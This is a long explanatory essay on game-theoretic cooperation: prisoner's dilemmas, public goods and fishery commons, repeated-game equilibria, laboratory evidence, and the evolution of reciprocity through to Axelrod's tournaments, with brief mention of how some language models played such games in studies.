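# How cooperation escapes prisoner's dilemmas and tragedies of the commons, and whether more rational agents would cooperate more

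## Prisoner's dilemmas and commons: the games and what rational play means in them

In a social dilemma, each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, or is strongly tempted to defect, although all would be better off if all cooperated. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest example, with two players and two moves each. The best-known large example is the tragedy of the commons, in which many people share a pasture or fishing ground and each has reason to take more than the resource can sustain. The vocabulary for both comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose.

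### The standard game

One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) has no prisoners in it. Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to hand over a cap or keep it. Say that a player's own cap is worth 1 to that player, the other's cap 2, and the two together 3. The payoffs are then these, with Rose's first:

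| | Bill gives (cooperates) | Bill keeps (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose gives (cooperates)** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Rose keeps (defects)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player cooperates by taking the action that lowers their own payoff and raises the other player's, and defects by not taking it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the same four payoffs to test AI models and describes cooperation as giving up 1 so that the other player gets 2. From here on, the standard game uses these payoffs.

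If Bill gives up his cap, Rose has 3 if she keeps hers and 2 if she gives it up. If Bill keeps his, she has 1 if she keeps hers and 0 if she gives it up. Keeping her cap leaves her better off by 1 in either case, and the same holds for Bill. So both keep their caps and have 1 each, though a swap would have given them 2 each.

Any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S produce the same dilemma. T is the temptation to defect alone (3 here), R the reward for mutual cooperation (2), P the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone (0). Some writers also require R to be at least the average of T and S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. The standard game meets this condition, since R is 2 and the average of T and S is 1.5.

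One move strictly dominates another if it does better whatever the other players do. Defection strictly dominates cooperation here, and Rose can work this out from her own payoffs, without guessing whether Bill is rational or kind. Some theorists deny that dominance determines the rational choice when both players reason alike, and hold that rational agents would cooperate even in a single game. A broader concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the standard game, though an equilibrium need not be good for any of the players.

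### Where the game came from

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that worked on military strategy, to test whether real players would reach the equilibrium. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) recounts that they had one pair play a version with unequal payoffs a hundred times for pennies. The two players would have earned nothing and 50 cents respectively if both had always defected, and 50 cents and a dollar if both had always cooperated. They actually earned 40 and 65 cents, which Flood and Dresher took as evidence against the equilibrium prediction.

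John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, disagreed. He wrote that a hundred rounds between the same two people amount to one large game, in which a strategy includes reactions to whatever the other player has done. He was also surprised at how little the pair had earned: "One would have thought them more rational." So Nash expected more rational players to cooperate more, at least when they would meet again.

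A few months later, the mathematician Albert Tucker had to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford, so he made up a story in which a prosecutor tempts two suspects, in separate cells, to confess against each other. Rasmusen (2005) dates Tucker's handout to May 1950 and gives its title as "A Two-Person Dilemma". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

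Nash's remark about long games also requires the concept of a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium whose threats and promises would still be worth carrying out when the time came. In a game with several stages, other Nash equilibria can rest on threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose that after the standard game each player may pay 1 to destroy 2 of the other's winnings, and that both vow to do so if the other defects. Mutual cooperation is now a Nash equilibrium, because a defector would end up with 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 2. But if Bill defects anyway, punishing him would cost Rose 1 and gain her nothing. If these payoffs are all she cares about, she won't do it, and Bill can foresee that. The only subgame perfect equilibrium of this two-stage game is therefore mutual defection with no punishment afterwards.

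### Public goods and the fishery

The public goods game extends the same structure to groups. In the version Tewolde and colleagues use, three players have one unit each and can contribute it to a common pot. The pot grows by half, and all three split it equally, whether or not they contributed. Each player ends with 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. If only two contribute, they end with 1 each and the third player ends with 2. A lone contributor ends with 0.5.

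Each unit contributed returns 1.5 units to the group but only 0.5 to the contributor, so contributing nothing is the dominant strategy. The dilemma exists for any multiplier greater than 1 and smaller than the number of players. Below 1, the group would gain nothing from contributions, and above the number of players, each contributor would get back more than they gave. Larger groups weaken the incentive to contribute, since with thirty players and the same multiplier, a contributor would get back only 0.05 of each unit.

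The temptation in a commons is to take too much, rather than to give too little, as in the public goods game. The example here is a fishery that Piatti, Jin and colleagues built in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) to study how AI agents manage a shared resource. Five fishers use a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they harvest, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If each fisher takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake is full again by the next month, so they can continue indefinitely.

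If one of them takes 20 tons, the five remove 60 in total and the remaining 40 double to 80, so the lake is no longer full. To refill it, they must leave 50 tons at the next harvest, which allows them to take 30, or 6 each.

| Tons caught | Month 1 | Month 2 | Total | Total if all take 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fisher who takes 20 | 20 | 6 | 26 | 20 |
| Each of the other four | 10 | 6 | 16 | 20 |
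| All five together | 60 | 30 | 90 | 100 |

A sole owner of the lake would never overfish like this, because catching 10 extra tons in the first month reduces the second month's catch by 20 tons. The fisher who overfishes keeps all 10 extra tons but loses only 4 of the 20.

Hardin (1968) made the commons famous with an argument based on that division of gain and loss. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he imagined herdsmen on a pasture open to all. The income from one more animal goes to its owner, while all the herdsmen share the damage to the grass, so each of them keeps adding animals and "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". Hardin credited the scenario to a nineteenth-century economist, William Forster Lloyd, and used it mostly to argue for coercive limits on how many children people have. He granted that an open pasture may work tolerably for centuries, as long as war, poaching and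 disease keep the numbers of people and animals low. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later answered him with cases of users who had made their own rules and preserved their commons.

The lake can be fished out within a month. If all five fishers take 20 tons at the first harvest, nothing remains to double, and each ends up with 20 tons instead of the 120 that restraint would have brought over a year. Being the only one to hold back doesn't help much. If the other four take 20 tons each and the fifth takes 10, the remaining 10 tons grow to 20, and an equal share of those is 4. The restrained fisher has 14 tons after two months, compared with 20 for taking as much as the others at the first harvest.

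The fishery differs from a prisoner's dilemma with more players. In the standard game, every additional act of cooperation raises the total payoff. In a commons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the total can peak well short of complete abstention, because an ungrazed pasture benefits nobody. The temptation to take more also grows as others hold back, since they leave more to take. And because the fishery runs over time, even a wholly selfish fisher has a reason to leave some fish for later. Whether taking 20 tons is better for that fisher in the long run depends on how the other four respond, but in the table they accept 6 tons each without responding.

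### When the problem is trust

Cooperation can also fail when neither side is tempted to exploit the other. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag if both wait for it, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Lowering the lone defector's payoff in the standard prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 1 produces this game. The best reply to cooperation is then cooperation (2 against 1), while the best reply to defection is still defection (1 against 0). The game therefore has two equilibria in which neither hunter randomizes: both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each.

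A hunter's best choice depends on how likely the partner seems to wait for the stag. If that chance is p, waiting brings 2p on average and the rabbit brings 1 for sure, so waiting is better when p is above one half. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, if p is the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperating brings 2p on average and defecting brings 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever p is. This is why the online text *Social Dilemmas* treats cooperation in the stag hunt as a matter of trust. A believable assurance may be all that two hunters need to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues note that in the prisoner's dilemma, defection remains dominant even after the players talk, if what they say isn't binding.

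The two games are easy to confuse in practice. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this case and cautions that, although defection is not inevitable in a stag hunt, getting everyone to hunt stag is still hard.

### What "rational" means

A rational agent chooses what best serves its own goals given its beliefs. Those goals need not be selfish, and unselfish agents can still face a prisoner's dilemma. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two charitable funds with $10,000 each to give away. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar. Each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units per dollar and is indifferent to the streets of the other's town. If both give to the climate, each values the outcome at 40,000 units. If both clean their own streets,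 each values it at 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first values the outcome at 50,000 and the second at 20,000. Subtracting 20,000 from each figure and dividing by 10,000 gives the payoffs of the standard prisoner's dilemma.

Conitzer and Oesterheld also show that even a small difference in goals can prevent cooperation. Two AI agents each supply one part of a service, at a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its worse part. Each agent wants the service to be good but earns a modest bonus for being the one with the lower quality. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The other then does better by dropping to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives each a payoff of 2.

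The payoffs in a game already include whatever concern a player has for others. Suppose the numbers in the standard game are coins, and Rose values a coin in Bill's pocket at more than half of one in her own. Paying 1 to give him 2 is then worth it to her whatever he does, so she rationally cooperates and faces no dilemma. When people cooperate in an experiment played for money, this may therefore be evidence about their values but not their reasoning. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, had people play just once, in one of four games that differed only in the money for mutual cooperation. Defection earned more money in all four, yet cooperation rose from 23% to 60% as that reward grew. These players evidently cared about more than money, though they also expected more cooperation from each other as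 the reward grew.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky built an example to exclude such sympathies. He argued in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) that the usual story is "fake" because hardly anybody can pretend not to care about a partner in the next cell. He replaced the partner with a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary agent that values only the number of paperclips. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the substance that would cure them can also be made into paperclips. Mutual cooperation saves two billion people and yields two paperclips, while mutual defection saves one billion and yields one. If only the humans defect, they save three billion people and the maximizer gets no paperclips. If only the maximizer defects, it gets three paperclips and no one is saved. The payoffs are those of the standard game, but few readers will feel that fairness requires giving up a billion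 lives for two paperclips. Both sides still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so the dilemma remains.

One commenter who teaches game theory replied that textbooks already define payoffs to cover everything a player cares about. Yudkowsky answered that students hear the definition but still picture money or years in prison. He did not say that he would defect.

### Two meanings of "cooperative"

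"Cooperate" is the name of a move, and that move can harm outsiders. For example, two firms that both keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. "Cooperative game theory" is a separate field that assumes groups can enforce their agreements.

The word also lumps together how often an agent cooperates and whether it can tell when cooperation benefits it. An agent that always cooperates loses to every defector it meets. Another may defect in a single standard game but cooperate reliably once a contract or a long relationship makes that worthwhile. Tewolde and colleagues found both tendencies among six large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In the standard game, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, an older model, averaged a payoff of 0.72, and a player can fall below 1 only by cooperating with defectors. In another version, the models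 proposed mediators and voted on them, and each player could then let the chosen mediator move for it. Players knew the mediator's plan in advance. The plan could depend on how many players had handed over their moves, so a mediator could, for example, cooperate only if both had. GPT-4o averaged 1.31 in this version, while the other five models, which had cooperated less in the standard game, averaged between 1.75 and 2.08.

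## How repeated play makes cooperation rational

In a single standard game, Rose gains 1 by keeping her cap, whatever Bill does. If the two are likely to meet again, keeping it may lose her more than that in later rounds, because Bill can respond to what she did. Repetition can therefore make cooperation worthwhile even for players who care only about their own payoffs and haven't signed a contract.

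After each round, the two players play the same game again with probability δ, called the continuation probability. They play 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two if δ is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. The same mathematics applies to a game that never ends but whose players are impatient, where δ is the weight they give to the next round's payoff relative to the current one.

### The grim trigger

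Suppose Bill follows the grim trigger strategy: he cooperates until Rose defects once, then defects for ever. If Rose always cooperates, she can expect 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). If she defects at once, she gets 3 in the first round. After that Bill always defects, so her best reply is to defect as well, for 1 a round, and her total is 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

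2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least one half. With other payoffs, the same steps give

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If Rose defects, she gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. At δ = 0.5 she can expect one later round on average, so she breaks even. Defecting later doesn't help her, because she faces the same comparison in every round.

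The threat is also credible, unlike the previous section's vow to give up 1 to destroy 2 of a defector's winnings. Bill punishes Rose by defecting, and if he expects her to defect from then on, defecting is his best reply anyway. Both playing grim trigger is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at least one half. The standard game allows no harsher punishment, since a player can always get at least 1 a round by defecting, so if grim trigger can't sustain constant mutual cooperation, no other strategy can.

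### The folk theorem

*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) generalised this argument. If players are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome they all prefer to some Nash equilibrium of the single game, by threatening to revert to that equilibrium for ever if anyone deviates. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) went further, proving that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each more than the other could hold them down to. After a deviation, each player holds the other's payoff down for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the original plan. If either fails to carry out the punishment, it starts again. Such results are called folk theorems.

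"Any feasible payoffs" includes some lopsided ones. Suppose Rose always cooperates while Bill cooperates in three rounds out of every five. She averages 1.2 per round and he averages 2.4. If the alternative is mutual defection, which gives each of them 1 per round, a patient Rose does better by accepting the unequal arrangement.

Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however high δ is. If Bill will defect in every round no matter what Rose does, her best response is to defect in every round too. So the folk theorem shows that cooperation is possible between rational players in a long relationship, but doesn't guarantee it.

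### A known last round

The argument so far requires that another round always be possible. Suppose instead that both players know they will play exactly a hundred rounds, as Flood and Dresher's pair did in 1950. In round 100 there are no later rounds to consider, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning carries back to round 1. Game theorists call this backward induction. Nash was right that a hundred rounds form one large game, but the only equilibrium outcome of that game is still defection in every round.

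Cooperation therefore depends more on whether the players know when the game will end than on how soon it ends. At δ = 0.9 a game lasts ten rounds on average and can sustain cooperation, while a game of exactly ten rounds cannot. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared the two kinds of game in the laboratory, keeping their expected lengths equal, and found more cooperation when the end was random.

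People nevertheless cooperate for long stretches in games with a known end. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that rational and selfish players could do so if one of them slightly doubted that the other was rational. In the model, Bill believes Rose is probably rational but sees a small probability q that she can play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

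Suppose Rose is in fact rational. If she ever does something that a tit-for-tat player would not, Bill learns that she is rational. Backward induction then leads both to defect in every remaining round. Her first unprovoked defection therefore earns her at most 3 in that round and 1 in every later round.

Bill, meanwhile, can test her at little risk by cooperating until she defects and defecting from then on. With n rounds left, he earns n more than he would from mutual defection if she plays tit-for-tat, and loses at most 1 if she doesn't. His expected gain is thus at least qn − 1, which is 9 if q is 0.1 and a hundred rounds remain. Rose can keep her total within 3 of his by imitating tit-for-tat. In the standard game, the proof by Kreps and colleagues implies that she will certainly keep up the imitation while more than 8/q + 2 rounds remain, which is 82 rounds if q is 0.1.

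The number of rounds in which anyone defects therefore has an upper limit that depends on q but not on the length of the game. In a thousand-round game with q at 0.1, both players cooperate in more than nine hundred rounds, at least in equilibria where it is impossible to improve both players' payoffs. The true number of cooperative rounds should be higher, because the limit is loose. Kreps and colleagues note that when Bill is certain he faces tit-for-tat, their formula allows ten rounds of defection, although defection should occur only in the last round.

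Cooperation can last even if Bill knows that Rose is rational, as long as she isn't sure that he knows. She will then imitate tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling him, and he will act as if fooled because he profits from it. Cooperation unravels from the start only if the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. This complicates the hope that more rational agents would cooperate more, because two agents whose rationality was common knowledge, and who knew when their dealings would end, would do worse than two who left some room for doubt.

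The result also depends on what the doubt is about. Kreps and colleagues considered a variant in which a player may simply enjoy returning cooperation. Cooperation then requires doubt on both sides, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that a theorist can support almost any outcome the folk theorem allows by choosing the right kind of "crazy" player, even if the probability of meeting one is arbitrarily small. The doubt can also be about the game instead of the player. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

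### How confident a player must be

Since cooperation and defection can both be equilibria, Rose has to guess which one Bill is playing. Suppose she is choosing between grim trigger and always defecting, and she thinks Bill follows grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects.

If Bill reciprocates, grim trigger earns her 2/(1 − δ), and constant defection earns her 3 + δ/(1 − δ). The difference in favour of cooperating is (2δ − 1)/(1 − δ). If Bill always defects, she gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round and the same as a defector afterwards, so trying to cooperate costs her 1. It is worth the risk if

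p × (2δ − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − p,

which simplifies to p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

| δ | Average number of rounds | Gain from cooperating if Bill reciprocates | Loss if he always defects | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | certainty |
| 0.67 | 3 | 1 | 1 | one half |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | one quarter |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 1 | one ninth |

Replacing grim trigger with tit-for-tat leaves these numbers unchanged, because the two strategies behave identically towards a constant cooperator and a constant defector. With the choice narrowed in this way, the repeated standard game is a stag hunt whenever δ is above one half, and Rose's problem is whether to trust the other player.

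The belief threshold depends on S, the payoff for cooperating alone, but the grim trigger condition does not. The formula (T − R)/(T − P) omits S because nobody receives it in equilibrium. But S matters to a player who isn't sure the other will cooperate. If S in the standard game fell from 0 to −7, mutual cooperation would still be an equilibrium from δ = 0.5 upwards, but at δ = 0.75 the confidence needed to cooperate would rise from one third to four fifths.

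### What people do when the end is uncertain

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the raw data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. In these experiments, each pair of subjects played a repeated game, called a match, and a random draw after every round decided whether it continued. When a match ended, the subjects moved on to new ones. Some experiments used single-round games for comparison.

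From these data they estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round of a match if the payoffs were somewhat more favorable to cooperation than in the standard game (equivalent to T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.5). The last row of the table shows the result of applying the belief threshold to the same payoffs.

| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match | 49% | 55% | 62% |
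| Seventh match | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth match | 20% | 50% | 81% |
| Confidence needed | certainty | 50% | 6% |

Beginners hardly respond to the chance of meeting again, while experienced players respond strongly. This explains why the experiments of the 1970s and 1980s, in which people played one match under each condition, found a weak effect of repetition.

The survey appeared in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2018, and its online appendix contains the same sample sizes, estimated effects and rates for the fifteenth match. The appendix also shows that leaving out Dal Bó and Fréchette's own papers barely changes the rates for the seventh match, but changes those for the fifteenth to 72%, 79% and 85%. These last three rates are based on only 270 players and six combinations of payoffs and δ, so they are weak evidence, as is any precise figure for very experienced players.

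A cooperative equilibrium makes cooperation more common but doesn't guarantee it, although economists often assume it does. In the pooled data, 53% of players opened with cooperation by the fifteenth match in games that had such an equilibrium, compared with 17% in games that had none. When a cooperative equilibrium existed but players needed to be more than 50% confident that the other would cooperate before it was worth trying, they cooperated about as rarely as in a single game. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation rates only where this threshold was very low, not wherever it was below 50%.

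Even when repeated play can sustain cooperation, the risk that a partner will defect can make defecting the better choice. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students play between 23 and 77 matches each. In one version, T was 50 points, R was 40, P was 25, S was 12, and δ was 0.5. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in this version because δ is above the required 0.4. But compared with always defecting, cooperating gains a player 5 points if the partner reciprocates and loses 13 if the partner doesn't, so the player must be at least 72% confident that the partner will reciprocate. A later analysis estimated that 76% of the players in this version always defected.

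Experience with other players shifts these beliefs. In the pooled data, players were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their last partner had done so. Groups that start near the threshold can therefore drift towards cooperation or defection depending on whom their members happen to meet early.

Most people use one of three strategies, which are constant defection, grim trigger and tit-for-tat. One experiment in the survey had payoffs equivalent to the standard game's, with δ at 0.75. An estimated 40% of its players used tit-for-tat, 30% always defected, 21% used grim trigger, and 9% used a suspicious version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection. Nobody cooperated unconditionally, and hardly anyone did in the other experiments.

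Tit-for-tat became famous for winning Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, but it relies on a threat to retaliate that a rational player may not carry out. Suppose both players use it and Bill defects once. If Rose copies him, they take turns exploiting each other and she gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on. If she lets it pass, both return to cooperating and get 2 a round, which is better for her whenever δ is above one half. Her threat is then not credible, though people do make such threats and carry them out.

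Generosity seems to matter little in these games. The survey describes an experiment in which people who gave away more money in a separate task also cooperated more, but only if the repeated game had no cooperative equilibrium. When it had one, most players said their main motive was to earn the most points in the long run. In another experiment, players could make their move depend on whether the round was the last, and they cooperated less if it was. This is what we would expect if people cooperate mainly to secure their partner's future cooperation.

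### Experience in games with a known end

Backward induction suggests that people should learn to defect in games of fixed length. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether they do. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel found out why in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), by reanalysing five of those experiments and running a new one. In the new experiment, students played up to 30 matches of either four or eight rounds. The "easy" version kept the standard game's balance between the temptation to defect and the reward for cooperating, but gave a lone cooperator a somewhat worse payoff. The "difficult" version had a larger temptation and a much worse payoff for a lone cooperator.

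The belief threshold also applies to such games. If grim trigger and constant defection are the only options in a standard game of H rounds, cooperating gains H − 2 against a partner who reciprocates and loses 1 against one who doesn't. The required confidence that the partner will reciprocate is therefore 1/(H − 1). For ten rounds that is one ninth, the same as for a random end at δ = 0.9. The table gives the thresholds for the four versions of the experiment and the cooperation rates that Embrey and colleagues observed.

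| Version | Confidence needed | First round, matches 1–15 | First round, matches 16–30 | Last round, matches 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | certainty | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the difficult eight-round version and the easy four-round version would have the same threshold. The two versions had statistically indistinguishable cooperation rates. If longer games produced more cooperation because people struggle to reason back through many rounds, the eight-round version should have had a higher rate. Longer games seem instead to encourage cooperation by making it more valuable.

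In every version, many players began by switching back and forth between cooperation and defection, then gradually settled on cooperating up to some round and defecting from then on, which raised cooperation in the early rounds. But players also learned to defect earlier, because the best reply to a partner who will defect from round 7 is to defect from round 6. In the easy eight-round version, among pairs who got past the first round, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came about one round earlier for every ten matches played. An experiment that stops after a few matches may therefore show the rise in cooperation but miss the later decline.

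Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each player and simulated a thousand matches to see where this leads. Cooperation soon fell below 10% in three of the versions. In the easy eight-round version it kept declining, but so slowly that more than 80% of the simulated players could still open with cooperation after long experience. Removing the most cooperative players from the simulation made only a limited difference, which suggests that the reputation effects of the 1982 model explain at most part of the delay. Andreoni and Miller had tested that model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) and judged it a good predictor.

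### Imperfect monitoring and larger groups

Grim trigger depends on players seeing each other's moves without error. In an experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, which the survey covers, the computer reversed each player's choice with a probability of one in eight, and players saw only the resulting moves. Two players who always intended to cooperate would both appear to do so in only 77% of rounds, so two players using grim trigger would start punishing after about four rounds on average and never stop. Yet if players ignored apparent defections, nothing would deter real ones, so they sometimes have to punish even when they believe that nobody has cheated.

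People adapt to this by becoming more patient with each other. Some wait for two or three apparent defections before they retaliate, and some return to cooperation after punishing for a while. In that experiment, the share of players using such strategies rose from 47% without errors to 74% with them. Many people still start by cooperating when they can't observe moves reliably, but Dal Bó and Fréchette report that in some of these experiments players had trouble sustaining cooperation to the end.

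With the same multiplier, grim trigger requires a higher δ in larger groups. In the three-player public goods game of the previous section, each player gets 1.5 a round if all contribute, 2 for being the only one to hold back, and 1 if nobody contributes, so the condition is again δ ≥ 0.5. With thirty players, a lone free rider gets 2.45, and δ must be at least 0.66.

Group size has a much larger effect on the trust that cooperation requires, because a single defector sets off everyone's grim trigger. At δ = 0.9, a player in the group of three should contribute if there is at least an 11% chance that both of the others will reciprocate. In the group of thirty, there must be at least a 21% chance that all 29 others will. If each of the other players reciprocates with a probability of 90%, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them do is 81% in the small group and 5% in the large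 one. For contributing to make sense in the large group, each of the others would have to be about 95% likely to reciprocate.

It can also become harder to punish one player without hurting the others. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example with three players who always receive identical payoffs, so two of them cannot hurt the third without hurting themselves equally. Threats that would deter defection if believed are then not credible. Their folk theorem for three or more players therefore requires that payoffs can vary independently enough for the group to reward those who carry out a punishment. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, likewise stresses that cooperation in large populations depends on who meets whom, what they know and which rewards and punishments they can use.

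In the fishery, whether restraint is rational depends heavily on how much damage one fisher can do before the others respond. Suppose no boat can carry more than 20 tons a month, and the other four fishers answer any overfishing by taking all they can. A fisher who takes 20 tons in the first month leaves a stock that grows back to 80. The five then take 16 tons each, which empties the lake. Restraint brings each fisher 10 tons a month for as long as the fishing lasts, and it is the better choice if δ is at least about 0.68. If the first fisher's boat could hold everything, that fisher could take all 60 tons that the others leave in the first month. The other four couldn't retaliate because no fish would be left, and restraint would be the better choice only if the fishing could be expected to last at least six months, which means a δ of at least 0.83.

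## How natural selection spreads or destroys cooperative strategies

In the repeated game, Rose and Bill cooperate because each works out how the other will respond. Natural selection can produce the same behaviour without this reasoning. It requires only that higher-earning strategies leave more copies, whether as offspring, imitated habits or computer programs. Payoffs then measure reproductive success, and the question is which strategies become common.

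### The replicator equation

Replicator dynamics are the standard model of this process. If x is the share of a population that uses a strategy, f is that strategy's average payoff and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population, the share changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(f − f̄).

Strategies that earn more than the average payoff become more common, and those that earn less become less common. For two strategies with payoffs f₁ and f₂, the replicator equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f₁ − f₂), where x is the share of the population using the first strategy.

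Suppose the members of a large population meet at random and play the standard game once. Defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators, so cooperators dwindle until none are left. If x is the share of cooperators, the average payoff is 1 + x, so it falls towards 1 as they disappear. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, concludes that selection in a randomly mixing population steadily lowers average fitness, and that cooperation needs another mechanism to survive.

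### How reciprocators invade

Repetition is one such mechanism. Suppose δ is 0.8, so a match lasts five rounds on average, and the population consists of tit-for-tat players and constant defectors.

| Average payoff per match | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 10 | 4 |
| **Constant defector** | 7 | 5 |

Two tit-for-tat players each earn 2 per round. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, the defector earns 3 and the tit-for-tat player earns 0 in the first round, then both earn 1 in each of the remaining four rounds.

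If a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat, these players average 10x + 4(1 − x), or 4 + 6x. Defectors average 7x + 5(1 − x), or 5 + 2x. The replicator equation is therefore dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 1). Tit-for-tat spreads if its share is above one quarter and dies out if it is below.

One quarter is also how confident a rational player had to be, at this δ, that the other player was a reciprocator before it was worth trying to cooperate. The calculation is the same, with the actual share of reciprocators in place of Rose's belief about Bill. Cooperation is therefore hard to start under selection for the same reason it is among rational players, and a population of defectors can stay that way indefinitely.

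A few reciprocators can overcome this if they meet each other more often than they would by chance. Suppose reciprocators are so rare that defectors meet almost only other defectors and earn 5 per match. If a fraction r of a reciprocator's matches are with other reciprocators, it earns an average of 10r + 4(1 − r), which is more than 5 when r is above 1/6. In matches of fifty rounds, the threshold falls to 1/51.

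In a finite population, a rare strategy can also pass the threshold by luck. Nowak reports that when payoffs affect reproduction only slightly and the threshold is below one third, a single mutant is more likely to take over than one whose strategy has no effect on reproduction. Tit-for-tat's threshold is below one third here. But a mutation with no effect takes over a population of 1,000 only once in 1,000 attempts, so a strategy that does somewhat better still fails nearly every time.

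### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod organised two computer tournaments around 1980. Contestants submitted programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first tournament drew 14 entries, and the game theorist Anatol Rapoport won it with tit-for-tat, the simplest program submitted.

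Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. This time he received 63, and he no longer told contestants how long the matches would be. Only Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, and he won again (Nowak and Sigmund 2007, *How Populations Cohere*). According to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, many of the new programs would have beaten tit-for-tat in the first tournament, because contestants had designed them with that tournament's entrants in mind.

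Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match, because it never defects more often. It won Axelrod's tournaments by earning a good total with many different partners. Axelrod concluded that a successful strategy is never the first to defect, retaliates promptly, forgives, doesn't try to outscore its partner and is easy to understand. He also simulated what would happen if each program's share of the field grew with its success. Programs that never defected first came to dominate, and programs that had done well by exploiting others declined once the programs they exploited were gone.

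These lessons depend on which strategies compete. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving programs and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns, and a program by Otto Borufsen, originally third, won 31%. The original runner-up usually finished around twelfth. Tit-for-tat was therefore likely, but not certain, to win even against these opponents.

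Tit-for-tat also faced unusually cooperative opponents. They cooperated in 75% of moves on average, and many contestants had designed their programs to cooperate with tit-for-tat. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, Borufsen's program came tenth and tit-for-tat did worse. In a tournament of 272 strategies without random errors, Borufsen's program came sixteenth, the highest of the original entries. Most of the leaders were programs that earlier researchers had trained with learning algorithms. These cooperated with each other but, contrary to Axelrod's advice, exploited weaker players. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

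### What errors do
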